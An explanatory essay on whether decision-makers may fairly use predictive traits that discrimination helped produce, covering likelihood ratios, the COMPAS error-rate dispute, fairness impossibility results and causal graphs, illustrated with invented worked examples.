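# Correlation, Causation and Fair Evidence: When a Predictive Trait Is Itself a Product of Discrimination

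## Predictors, evidence and causes: the ideas needed

Courts, lenders, employers and insurers sort people by recorded traits because they cannot look up the fact they care about, such as guilt, repayment or a future accident. Discrimination helps produce some of the traits that predict these facts. Scholars in moral philosophy, law and computer science have studied whether a decision-maker may fairly use such a trait, but the three fields have mostly worked separately.

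In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) imagine a criminal court that already has evidence specific to the case, such as a victim's testimony. To corroborate it, the court adds the defendant's low household income and childhood exposure to violence. Both traits strongly predict crime. They are also more common in minority groups, because discrimination in hiring keeps members of these groups out of well-paid jobs, and poverty, segregation and a lack of investment in their neighbourhoods leave more of them exposed to violence. The court never considers race, and it judges two defendants with the same income and the same childhood alike, whichever group they belong to.

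Two claims about this court seem true. The first is that the traits are relevant evidence, since learning that a defendant has them makes guilt somewhat more probable. The second is that many defendants have the traits because somebody wronged them or their parents.

Suppose the court convicts an innocent defendant from a minority group, partly on the basis of these traits. Outside that group, the same person would probably have grown up with more money and less violence, and would have run a smaller risk of wrongful conviction. Di Bello and colleagues find this unfair. They consider the reply that the bias lies in society and the trial only inherits it. They find this reply somewhat plausible, because it is unclear to whom the defendant should complain, but hold that people who design courts have a duty to take the surrounding society into account. This may establish who is responsible,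 but it doesn't explain why relevant evidence would be unfair to use. Explaining that requires more care about what "relevant" and "because" mean.

A classifier is any procedure that takes in a person's traits and returns a label, such as "convict" or "high risk". It can be software, a points table or, in the idealised treatment of Di Bello and colleagues, a whole trial. The traits it takes in are called predictors. The outcome is the fact that the classifier is used to establish or forecast. In a trial the outcome is guilt, in a bail hearing it is reoffending, and for a lender it is repayment. A protected characteristic is a group trait, such as race, sex or religion, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. The base rate is the share of a population that has the outcome.

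### How a trait counts as evidence

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 file a claim within the year, so the base rate is 10%. Among the drivers who file a claim, 40% park on the street, compared with 20% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of street parking is 40% divided by 20%, or 2, which means the trait is twice as common among people with the outcome as among people without it.

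The effect on a probability is easiest to calculate in odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule: the odds after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. Counting drivers gives the same answer. Forty drivers with claims and 180 without them park on the street, and 40 out of 220 is about 18%.

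Street parking therefore nearly doubles the chance of a claim, to 18%, but a claim is still unlikely. The 18% is the share of street parkers who claim, whereas the 40% is the share of claimants who park on the street. Lawyers call confusing the two directions the prosecutor's fallacy, because it tends to favour the prosecution. Suppose blood from a crime scene matches a defendant, and 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. If the prior probability that the defendant is the source was 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, not the 95% that someone making this mistake would infer.

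A related mistake is to look at only one of the two percentages. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a prosecutor points out that a child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. The strength of this evidence also depends on what percentage of abused children rock. If that is 3% too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

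The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes two common measures of probative value, the legal term for the strength of a piece of evidence. Some writers use the likelihood ratio, and others use the change in probability, which for street parking is the step from 10% to 18%. The change depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 50%, the same likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 67%. Measured by the change in probability, the same fact can have high probative value in one trial and little or none in another. A husband's history of battering his wife does little to prove that he killed her if the other evidence shows that she fell down an escalator while shopping. It does much more if she died of injuries at home and the question is whether she fell or he struck her.

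The calculation uses only two frequencies and a base rate, which matters for the court with its two traits. A trait is evidence in this sense if it correlates with the outcome, whatever the reason for the correlation. Street parking might cause claims, because passing cars scrape parked ones. It might cause none, and simply be common in dense districts where drivers crash more often. Or landlords might have spent decades refusing garages to tenants of one religion and pushing them into those districts. In each case, if the frequencies are 40% and 20%, the ratio is 2, and an insurer who learns that a driver parks on the street is right to raise the estimated chance of a claim from 10% to 18%.

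That makes the claim that income and childhood violence are relevant easy to defend, but also modest. A trait can have a likelihood ratio above 1 however people came to have it, so its predictive success neither shows how that happened nor excuses what happened.

In practice, nobody has the two percentages for most traits, so fact-finders rely on background experience. Even where data exist, someone has to choose which population to count, which might be the country, the town or the street. Di Bello and colleagues call the probative value of their two traits strong but don't give a ratio. The puzzle still arises without an exact figure, because it needs only a ratio above 1. The missing figure would matter more to a real court deciding how much weight to give a defendant's childhood.

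### Three meanings of "admissible"

If relevance is this easy to establish, it can hardly be the only test of what a decision-maker may use. People often call evidence that passes the further test "admissible", but they use that word in at least three senses.

Evidence is admissible if the rules of evidence allow the judge or jury to consider it. Relevance is a separate and lower standard. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 401 requires only "a tendency to make a fact more or less probable". This is usually read to mean that evidence is relevant if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1, though some evidence scholars object that courts are even less strict. For example, courts hear evidence that an accused man drove to a certain town even when it fits the prosecution's story of a planned murder exactly as well as the defence's story of a visit to his mother, which makes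 the likelihood ratio 1.

Much relevant evidence is still excluded. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude it when the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its probative value. Other rules bar hearsay and, for certain purposes, evidence of a person's character. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought most such exclusions were mistakes. He would have excluded relevant evidence only when it was superfluous or caused too much delay, expense or vexation. His critics answer that he overvalued truth and undervalued procedural fairness. The case of the two traits raises roughly the same disagreement.

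Discrimination law makes a different distinction, between traits that an employer, lender or public body may lawfully use and traits whose use makes it liable. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), an article on risk assessment in criminal justice, describes two frameworks in US law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact concerns practices that affect groups unevenly. An adequate justification defeats either kind of claim, and the legal tests for adequacy are complex.

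Computer scientists use the word "admissible" in yet another way. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) call a variable admissible if a protected characteristic is allowed to influence the decision through it. Their example is a well-known dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, and department by department, the figures slightly favoured women. Someone who considers the choice of department a fair basis for admission will label it admissible, and the gap that arises through it then doesn't count as discrimination. The paper does not label an applicant's hobbies admissible, although gender can influence those too.

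The labels must come from the user because, as Salimi and colleagues acknowledge, no computation can supply them. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) illustrates this with a loan application. The type and duration of the loan are admissible because they express the applicant's preferences, while income, education and zip code are neither admissible nor inadmissible. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) still uses the term, defining admissible attributes as those that may influence the result even if sensitive attributes affect them.

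The difference between these meanings matters when a trait may be a product of discrimination. Under Rule 401 that origin is irrelevant, but it is almost the only thing that matters when a programmer decides whether to label the trait admissible. A programmer who labels household income admissible has already decided the issue that made the imagined court so troubling. The software will then certify the result as fair, but the certification is reliable only if that moral judgment was right.

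### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

One can examine whom a classifier's mistakes affect instead of vetting traits one at a time. The best-known attempt concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, classed scores of 5 or more as higher risk, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Their counts are below.

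| | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, no new arrest | Flagged, new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 805 | 990 | 1,369 | 532 |
| White defendants | 349 | 1,139 | 505 | 461 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags. Of the 1,795 Black defendants without the outcome, the classifier flagged 805 (44.85%) and did not flag the other 990. Of the 1,488 white defendants without the outcome, it flagged 349 (23.45%). Among defendants without the outcome, Black defendants were therefore nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

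*Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, misdefines the false positive rate by dividing the wrong flags by everyone the tool predicted to have the trait. That gives the share of flags that are wrong, a different quantity. With the COMPAS counts, this mistake would reverse the finding, because 37% of the flags on Black defendants were wrong, against 41% of those on white defendants.

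The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier fails to flag. For COMPAS, it was 27.99% for Black defendants and 47.72% for white defendants. Classification parity requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups, and COMPAS violates it.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It pointed to predictive parity, which requires that people who are flagged, or who get the same score, have the outcome equally often in each group. COMPAS does quite well by that standard. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The tool also did not take race as an input. Mayson thinks both sides were right but emphasised different measures of equality.

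Could a better tool satisfy both? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that it could not, as long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The argument is short. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of wrong flags is the false positive rate (FPR) times (1 − p)N. The number of correct flags is one minus the false negative rate (FNR), times pN. The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV), fixes the ratio of wrong to correct flags at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives:

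FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the group with the higher odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), must also have the higher false positive rate. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool whose flags were right 60% of the time in both groups, and which missed 35% of reoffenders in both, would have false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The formula produces this gap from the difference in base rates, without any term for prejudice.

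Mayson gives an example with two groups of ten people. Two people in group A and one in group B will have a new arrest. A tool flags four people in A and two in B, and half of its flags are right in each group, so predictive parity holds. But it wrongly flags two of the eight people in A who will not have a new arrest (25%) and one of the nine in B (11%). Flagging more people in B until the false positive rate there also reaches 25% lowers the accuracy of B's flags to about 31%. Lowering the accuracy of A's flags to match requires missing half of the people in A who will have a new arrest while missing none in B, which creates another disparity.

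The proof gives no reason to prefer predictive parity over equal error rates, or vice versa. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that no statistic can substitute for it. But the proof does establish that unequal error rates do not by themselves show a defect in the tool, since a tool that meets predictive parity will have unequal error rates whenever base rates differ.

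*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the two-year data set was built, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the shares of correct flags but hardly moves the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding stands. A deeper worry is that all these numbers use a new arrest as the outcome, which Mayson calls a poor proxy for crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

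False positive rates also depend on whom the police bring in, which has nothing to do with how a tool scores anyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) traces this to the rate's denominator, the number of people who do not reoffend. If more such people enter the pool and the tool flags none of them, the number of wrong flags stays the same and the rate falls. If 600 of them were added to the Black defendants in Broward County, the rate would drop from 45% to about 34%, though every original defendant would keep the same score.

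### Causal graphs and the do-operation

Likelihood ratios and error rates consist entirely of frequencies, which cannot show whether a characteristic influences a decision or is only correlated with something that does. Researchers use causal graphs to express that difference. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, so intervening to change A also changes B or the probability of B. Arrows may not form a loop, so no variable can be its own cause.

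The two main causal patterns needed here are the common cause and the mediator. A common cause influences two variables that may have no influence on each other. If dense traffic explains both street parking and collisions, then parking and claims will correlate even though moving a car into a garage would not prevent any collisions. A mediator is a variable through which a cause influences its effect. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives an example in which race affects educational opportunities, opportunities affect test scores, and a decision depends on the scores alone. Race therefore influences the decision even though the decision-makers don't consider it.

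```
Common cause:   dense district --> street parking
                dense district --> insurance claim

Mediators:      minority status --> low household income --> verdict
                minority status --> childhood violence   --> verdict
```

The lower half of the diagram is a slightly simplified version of the graph Di Bello and colleagues draw for their court. The arrows out of minority status stand for segregation, underinvestment and discrimination in hiring. The arrows into the verdict are there because the court has chosen to use the two traits as evidence.

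The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for changing a variable by intervention, called the do-operation. To compute the effect of do(A = a), we delete every arrow that points into A, set A to the value a, leave the rest of the graph unchanged, and work out what happens downstream. Deleting the incoming arrows is essential because A then no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

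The insurer's drivers show how this differs from ordinary conditioning, which looks only at the people who happen to have A = a. Among drivers observed to park on the street, 18% file a claim. Suppose the city closes every garage, so that all 1,000 drivers must park on the street. If the common-cause graph is right and parking itself does no harm, the claim rate stays at 10%, because the operation cuts the arrow from district to parking and no arrow leads from parking to claims. If street parking itself causes the extra claims, and nothing else links the two, the rate rises to 18%. The insurer's original records are identical in both cases.

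Salimi and colleagues note that setting a variable and observing it give the same probabilities when no arrow points into it, because there are no arrows to cut. This is true of gender in their graph of the Berkeley example, which makes it convenient to model. But applicants' gender and hobbies both affect which department they apply to, so the admission rate among people who chose computer science can differ from the rate that would result if everyone had to apply there.

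For the court, the operation sets a defendant's minority status, leaves every other mechanism in place, and lets the change affect the verdict through income and childhood. If the probability of conviction changes, minority status causally influences the verdict. Setting income directly would instead delete the arrow from minority status to income, so the result would show only whether income affects the verdict, which was already known. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to "set" a person's race, and their objection deserves separate discussion.

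Conclusions drawn from a causal graph also depend as much on the arrows it omits as on those it includes. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) offers a standard template that separates variables the protected characteristic may influence from those it does not, and gives zip code as an example of the second kind. Salimi and colleagues, by contrast, remark that zip code tends to predict race because of a history of segregation. This suggests an arrow from race to zip code, which the template omits, and a lender's data would look the same whichever graph is right.

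## Correlation with a group and influence of the group

Error rates are only frequencies, so unequal rates do not show whether group membership influenced a decision or was merely correlated with something that did. Several philosophers have invented cases in which group membership clearly has no influence, and they argue that the unequal rates in those cases are not unfair.

### Two rooms and two class sections

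In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines that everyone receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go into one of two rooms, also at random, and an algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 0.5. No other algorithm could be expected to do as well, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

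Di Bello and colleagues replace heads with guilt. The score is now a person's chance of having committed a crime, and a score above 0.5 leads to conviction. Each room has 20 people. In the first, ten have a chance of 0.9 and ten have 0.1. In the second, ten have 0.6 and ten have 0.4. If the actual frequencies match these chances, the results are as follows.

| | Convicted, innocent | Convicted, guilty | Acquitted, innocent | Acquitted, guilty |
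|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second room | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Each room has ten innocent people. The algorithm convicts one in the first room and four in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. In Chouldechova's proof, unequal base rates explain the gap, but they cannot explain it here because half of the people in each room are guilty. The rates differ because everyone in the first room is a fairly clear case, while everyone in the second is close to the threshold, where mistakes are common. A person with a score of 0.6 would be convicted in either room.

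Hedden's own figures give a smaller gap, with false positive rates of 3 in 10 and 4 in 10, but they still violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden lists. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. The rooms also meet only one of two requirements that are usually grouped together as predictive parity. People with the same score are guilty equally often in both rooms, but in the table, 90% of convictions are correct in the first room, compared with 60% in the second.

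Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a similar argument with student papers. A professor grades two class sections by the same criteria, such as grammar, structure and originality. These are reliable but fallible signs of whether a paper deserves an A, and one section happens to have written better papers.

Suppose each section has 30 students, and the professor gives 20 As in the stronger section and 10 in the weaker one. In both sections, 80% of the papers with an A deserve it, as do 20% of the papers without one. Then 18 papers in the stronger section deserve an A, and 2 of them (11%) don't get one. In the weaker section, 12 papers deserve an A, and 4 of them (33%) don't get one.

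A student in the weaker section could complain that good papers there miss an A three times as often. The professor could answer that the same paper would have received the same grade in the other section. This answer seems complete, because switching sections would not get the student a better grade, however large the gap between them.

### Age and religion

The unequal rates between rooms or class sections seem harmless, perhaps because nobody has suffered for belonging to one. Unequal rates between religious groups are harder to dismiss. Di Bello and colleagues adapt a case from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), in which a trial system counts youth as evidence of violent crime because young people commit more of it. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county but older in another, because migration, urbanisation and employment followed a different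 pattern there.

Suppose a crude rule flags everyone who is young, and each county has 1,000 innocent Christians and 1,000 innocent Muslims. In the first county, 60% of the innocent Christians and 30% of the innocent Muslims are young. In the second county, the percentages are reversed.

| | Innocent Christians flagged | Innocent Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First county | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
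| Second county | 300 (30%) | 600 (60%) |
| Both counties together | 900 (45%) | 900 (45%) |

If unequal false positive rates amount to bias, the same rule is biased against Christians in one county, biased against Muslims in the other, and unbiased when the two counties are combined. Di Bello and colleagues think that a single trial system cannot be biased against both religions.

A defender of classification parity could reply that bias is local, and that a rule can disadvantage Christians in one place and Muslims in another. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the rule treated anyone differently because of their religion. If an innocent 20-year-old Christian in the first county became a Muslim, she would still be 20 and the rule would still flag her. A causal graph would have an arrow from age to the verdict but none from religion to age. Religion and age are correlated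 because they share causes such as migration. The rule may well be unfair to young people, as Di Bello and colleagues acknowledge, but that is a separate objection from religious bias.

*Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, an earlier paper by the same authors, describes the case with two invented groups. Judges rely on youth as evidence, and the Orange group contains more young people than the Green group. Relying on youth is unobjectionable as long as being Orange does not itself make anyone more likely to be misclassified. If it does, the decisions are unfair even when no judge intends to use group membership.

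*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, describes Beigang's proposed remedy of measuring error rates on matched data, which means comparing members of the two groups who are similar in other respects. The rule flags every innocent 20-year-old, so the religious gap disappears once age is matched.

However, matching can also remove a gap caused by a group's influence. In the court that relies on household income and childhood violence, matching defendants on those two traits would show no disparity between minority and majority defendants, even though minority status influences both traits. Choosing what to match on therefore requires first knowing which traits the group influences.

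### A biased jury with equal error rates

The opposite can happen too. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that is more inclined to convict Black defendants than white defendants on the same evidence. The prosecutors are also biased, charging white people only when the evidence is strong but Black people even when it is weak. The paper gives no figures, but with some figures the two biases could cancel out.

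| | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| White, strong evidence | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| Black, strong evidence | 30 of 100 | 45 of 300 |
| Black, weak evidence | 10 of 100 | 25 of 50 |
| All Black defendants | 40 of 200 | 70 of 350 |

The jury wrongly convicts 20% of innocent defendants and wrongly acquits 20% of guilty defendants in each group, so classification parity holds. But when the evidence is strong, it convicts 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white defendants. The overall conviction rates don't show this difference because prosecutors also charged 100 innocent Black people on evidence so weak that the jury acquitted most of them, which lowered the rate for innocent Black defendants to 20%.

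An unbiased jury would fail the test of classification parity. Suppose it convicted 20 of the 100 innocent Black defendants who faced strong evidence, the same rate as for white defendants, and 5 of the 100 who faced weak evidence. The false positive rate would be 12.5% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants. Someone who judged by classification parity alone would approve of the biased jury and object to the unbiased one.

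This case and the two counties both count against classification parity as a test of fairness. Parity fails in each county although religion influences no verdict, so it isn't necessary for fairness between religious groups. It isn't sufficient either, since it holds for the biased jury. Di Bello and colleagues explain both failures in the same way. Each Black defendant can truthfully complain that the jury would have treated them more leniently had they been white, while no Christian or Muslim in the two counties can make the same kind of complaint about their religion.

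Unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. Data on exonerations suggest that courts wrongly convict Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, and Di Bello and colleagues take this as a sign of unfair treatment unless someone can give a race-neutral explanation. Hedden agrees that violating a fairness criterion may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, but adds that the strength of this evidence depends on background facts, such as how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that a decision-maker does not care about the groups equally.

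### Replies to the counterexamples

One objection is that people in these examples enter their groups at random. Di Bello and colleagues cite Søgaard, Kappel and Grünbaum (2024) for this point, and agree that it weakens the cases of the rooms and the class sections. Before anyone enters a room, the two rooms have the same expected false positive rate. A defender of parity can therefore say that the criterion concerns expected rates, and that the gap arose by chance and would probably shrink if the rooms were larger. This seems a good reply to Hedden's example, but it doesn't work for the two counties, because nobody assigns religions at random and the gap would remain however many people lived in each county.

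Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to the coin analogy. The label on a coin describes only that coin, and one could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A court cannot release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so the developers of COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier, had to use data on thousands of other defendants.

They argue that this difference matters morally. A car insurer might set a driver's premium from the driver's own record, or from the accidents of other people of the same age and gender. The second method seems to conflict with a right to be treated as an individual. Good enough consequences can justify overriding this right. But the justification might also require that the harm of mistakes be proportionate between groups, and equal error rates might make it proportionate. If so, classification parity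 could be necessary for predictions based on other people's data, even though it is unnecessary for coins.

Some philosophers deny that this right exists or that the distinction is clear. Schauer, for example, points out that judging people on individual evidence also relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that tossing one coin a thousand times is different from tossing a thousand coins once, because only the second uses information about other coins.

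They are right that an example in which parity is unnecessary for one kind of prediction doesn't show that it is unnecessary for another. But they show only that it might be necessary, and they don't claim to know which criterion would be required. The rule about age also looks like a bad case for them, since it does judge people by what others of the same age have done. If that wrongs a young Christian, it wrongs a young Muslim in the same way, and it is hard to see what the difference between the religions' error rates adds.

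Lazar and Stone (2023), who call their subject predictive justice, disagree more directly with the causal diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged. They think this is especially serious when the lower accuracy results from earlier injustice, because using the model then reinforces that injustice.

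Hedden's algorithm passes this test because nobody could improve its predictions for the second room, but the rule about age might fail it. Suppose Muslims are a disadvantaged group, the rule makes more mistakes about them, and the court could reduce those mistakes by using better evidence than age. Lazar and Stone could then call the system unfair to Muslims even though religion doesn't influence any verdict. On this view, a decision-maker can owe a group more accurate predictions even if it hasn't treated any member differently because of their membership in the group. The counterexamples don't refute this view, since they show only that unequal error rates aren't always unfair. But the view doesn't support classification parity either, because it depends on who is disadvantaged and what improvements are available, and equal error rates don't show either of these things.

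### Equal scores and equal predictive values

Hedden's example does not rule out calibration within groups as a condition of fairness, and Hedden finds the condition attractive. If calibration fails, the same score is evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups. Hu (2025), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that calibration does not give scores the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups at once.

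Suppose that half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants with a score of 0.5 reoffend. The score is calibrated for race. But among the same defendants, 70% of the young and 30% of the old might reoffend, so the score is not calibrated for age. Adding age to the model only moves the problem to some other group. In the extreme case, the defendants with a score of 0.5 who will reoffend are themselves a group, and their correct score is 1, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

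Defenders of calibration can sensibly restrict it to groups that matter socially, as defenders of classification parity already do, but statistics alone can't determine which groups those are. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen denies that calibration is necessary for fairness at all. In ordinary hiring, people don't think that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason to treat algorithms differently. On this view, it could in principle be fair to adjust an algorithm's results to counteract unequal false positive rates.

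Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends nearly the opposite position. Hinsch holds that the only formal criterion of procedural fairness is that a model's predictions be correct equally often in every demographic group, within a range of tolerable differences. This criterion is the part of predictive parity that concerns flags.

The false positive rate is measured among people who truly lack the outcome, but a decision-maker who needs a prediction knows whom the model flagged, not who those people are. Hinsch cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence, and concludes that the relevant risk of error is the share of flags that are wrong. Unequal base rates alone can produce unequal false positive rates, so Hinsch thinks one must always check the predictive values to learn whether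 the model is at fault.

Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. For him, the chance of a false alarm is the false positive rate. But the security staff don't know he is innocent, and Hinsch thinks it would be indefensible to demand that they never act on their reasonable expectations when these differ from his. That seems right for a single search but less convincing for the design of a criminal court. An innocent defendant can ask for a system that doesn't expose innocent people to a higher risk because of their race, and the designers can consider that request without knowing who is innocent.

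The requirement of equal predictive values also has counterexamples. In the two rooms, 90% and 60% of the convictions were correct, so Hedden's algorithm fails this requirement even though the room had no influence. Hinsch could reply that rooms are not demographic groups, but a historical accident might also leave one religion with clearer cases than another.

The test can also miss bias. Suppose a jury convicts white defendants when their probability of guilt is above 75%, and Black defendants when it is above 65%. All the white defendants it convicts have an 80% probability of guilt, while half of the Black defendants it convicts have a 90% probability and half have a 70% probability. Then 80% of the convictions are correct in both groups. If everyone the jury acquits has a 30% probability of guilt, the acquittals are also equally reliable. Yet the jury would have acquitted the Black defendants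 whose probability of guilt was 70% if they had been white.

Hinsch thinks that a practice that passes the procedural test must also meet two requirements of distributive justice to be just. Its burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and they must be compatible with a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society as a whole. On this view, the court that uses income and childhood violence conducts a procedurally fair trial if its convictions are correct equally often for minority and majority defendants. The discrimination that lowered the incomes can matter only in assessing the distribution of burdens.

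This division has the advantage that a sound prediction doesn't excuse an unjust result. But it also means that a wrongly convicted minority defendant has no procedural complaint about the role discrimination played in the conviction. Hinsch disagrees with Di Bello and colleagues about whether the defendant has such a complaint.

### An unjust common cause

In the cases so far where group membership does not influence the predictor, the correlation has had a fairly innocent history. The Christians' youth, for example, did not result from any wrong done to them. But a predictor can also correlate with a group because of a terrible injustice, even when membership of the group does not cause the predictor.

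Suppose a government once seized the farms in one valley for the coal under them. It moved the families to a district where a small religious order ran the only schools, and most of the families adopted its faith. Their descendants are still poorer than their neighbours. Nobody has ever discriminated against members of the faith, and joining or leaving it doesn't affect anyone's wealth.

```
seizure of farms --> membership of the faith
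seizure of farms --> low household wealth --> loan refused
```

A lender receives applications from 1,000 descendants of these families and 1,000 other people, all of whom would repay a loan. Of the descendants, 80% belong to the faith and 70% are poor. Of the others, 20% belong to the faith and 20% are poor. Within each population, poverty is equally common inside and outside the faith. The lender refuses everyone who is poor.

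| | Descendants refused | Others refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the faith | 560 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 140 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The lender wrongly refuses 60% of the members and 30% of everyone else. These are the same rates as for Christians and Muslims in the first county, and the causal diagnosis is the same. Changing people's religion would not change their wealth, so no member can complain that the lender would have approved the loan had they belonged to another faith. But injustice caused many of these applicants' low wealth, whereas it does not cause youth. Many of them can truthfully say that the lender would have approved the loan if the government had not taken their family's farm.

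Hedden discusses a similar case, a variant of the rooms in which people acquire the relevant features through an unfair process and only then enter a room at random. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is still not unfair to anyone in virtue of their room, although there may be unfairness elsewhere in the system. The same can be said of the faith. But membership of the faith, unlike being in a particular room, is good evidence that someone suffered the injustice, since 80% of members are descendants, compared with only 20% of everyone else.

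A supporter of the causal approach could respond that religion is the wrong group to consider. Descent from the valley does influence wealth, and if descent is treated as the protected characteristic, the lender's rule no longer looks fair. Di Bello and colleagues' view allows this response, because they regard the list of relevant groups as a matter for moral judgment and policy. The figures also support it. Descendants outside the faith have the same complaint as those within it, and a remedy for members alone would exclude 140 descendants while including 40 people whose families lost nothing.

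But the only reason to add descent to the list is that we already know about the seizure and consider it unjust. That injustice then explains what is wrong with the lender's rule, and the group serves mainly to identify the victims. Someone who started from the usual list of race, sex and religion, and checked whether each one influenced wealth, could find nothing wrong with the rule.

The example also depends on why the government chose the valley. If it took the farms because the people there already held a despised faith, the grandparents' religion did influence the family's wealth, and the case becomes much more like that of the court that relies on incomes lowered by discrimination. The lender's records might be identical either way, because they contain today's wealth and perhaps today's religion, but not why officials took the land.

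## Direct influence, indirect influence and acceptable causal paths

Minority status, unlike religion in the valley example, influences the verdicts of the court that relies on income and childhood violence. Di Bello and colleagues call this influence indirect because it runs through other traits. Direct influence involves no intermediate trait, as when a lender deducts points from every minority applicant.

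Some indirect influence closely resembles direct influence. Suppose a lender ignores race but deducts points from applicants who speak a certain language at home. Of 1,000 minority applicants, 800 speak it, as do 50 of 1,000 majority applicants. Whichever language they speak, 20% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants would default. Then 165 of the 850 speakers would default (19%), compared with 135 of the other 1,150 applicants (12%). Speaking the language is evidence that an applicant will default, but only because speakers are more likely to belong to the minority. A lender who already knew an applicant's race would learn nothing more about the risk of default from the language.

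Unlike the language, which is a stand-in for race, income predicts default in its own right if poorer applicants default more often within each group. Income is then useful even to a lender who knows everyone's race, and even if discrimination lowered it. But income can also be partly a stand-in for race. If minority applicants have less family wealth to fall back on, and the lender has no record of wealth, a model will give income extra weight because low income is also a sign of minority status.

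### Deleting the protected characteristic

Removing race from the data can create an unfairness that wasn't there before. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this in its discussion of "fairness through unawareness", the standard that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected characteristic. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else, so predicting accidents from car color without accounting for race can overestimate their risk.

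```
race --> red car <-- aggressive driving --> accidents
```

Suppose a driver's aggression, U, has a variance of 1, and each unit of U adds $100 to expected accident costs. A driver's liking for red equals U, plus 2 for members of this race, who make up half of all drivers. An insurer who records only the liking for red can't tell whether it comes from race or aggression. The best linear formula charges $50 per unit of liking, so a member of this race pays $100 more than an equally aggressive driver of another race.

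If the insurer also records race, the best formula charges $100 per unit of liking for red and subtracts $200 for members of this race. The subtraction cancels the extra charge that comes from race's effect on liking for red, so equally aggressive drivers pay the same. The insurer has to include race in the formula to get this result.

Adding race doesn't always help. In another of their examples, segregation influences where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A model that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race will then reproduce the real influence of race on who gets arrested.

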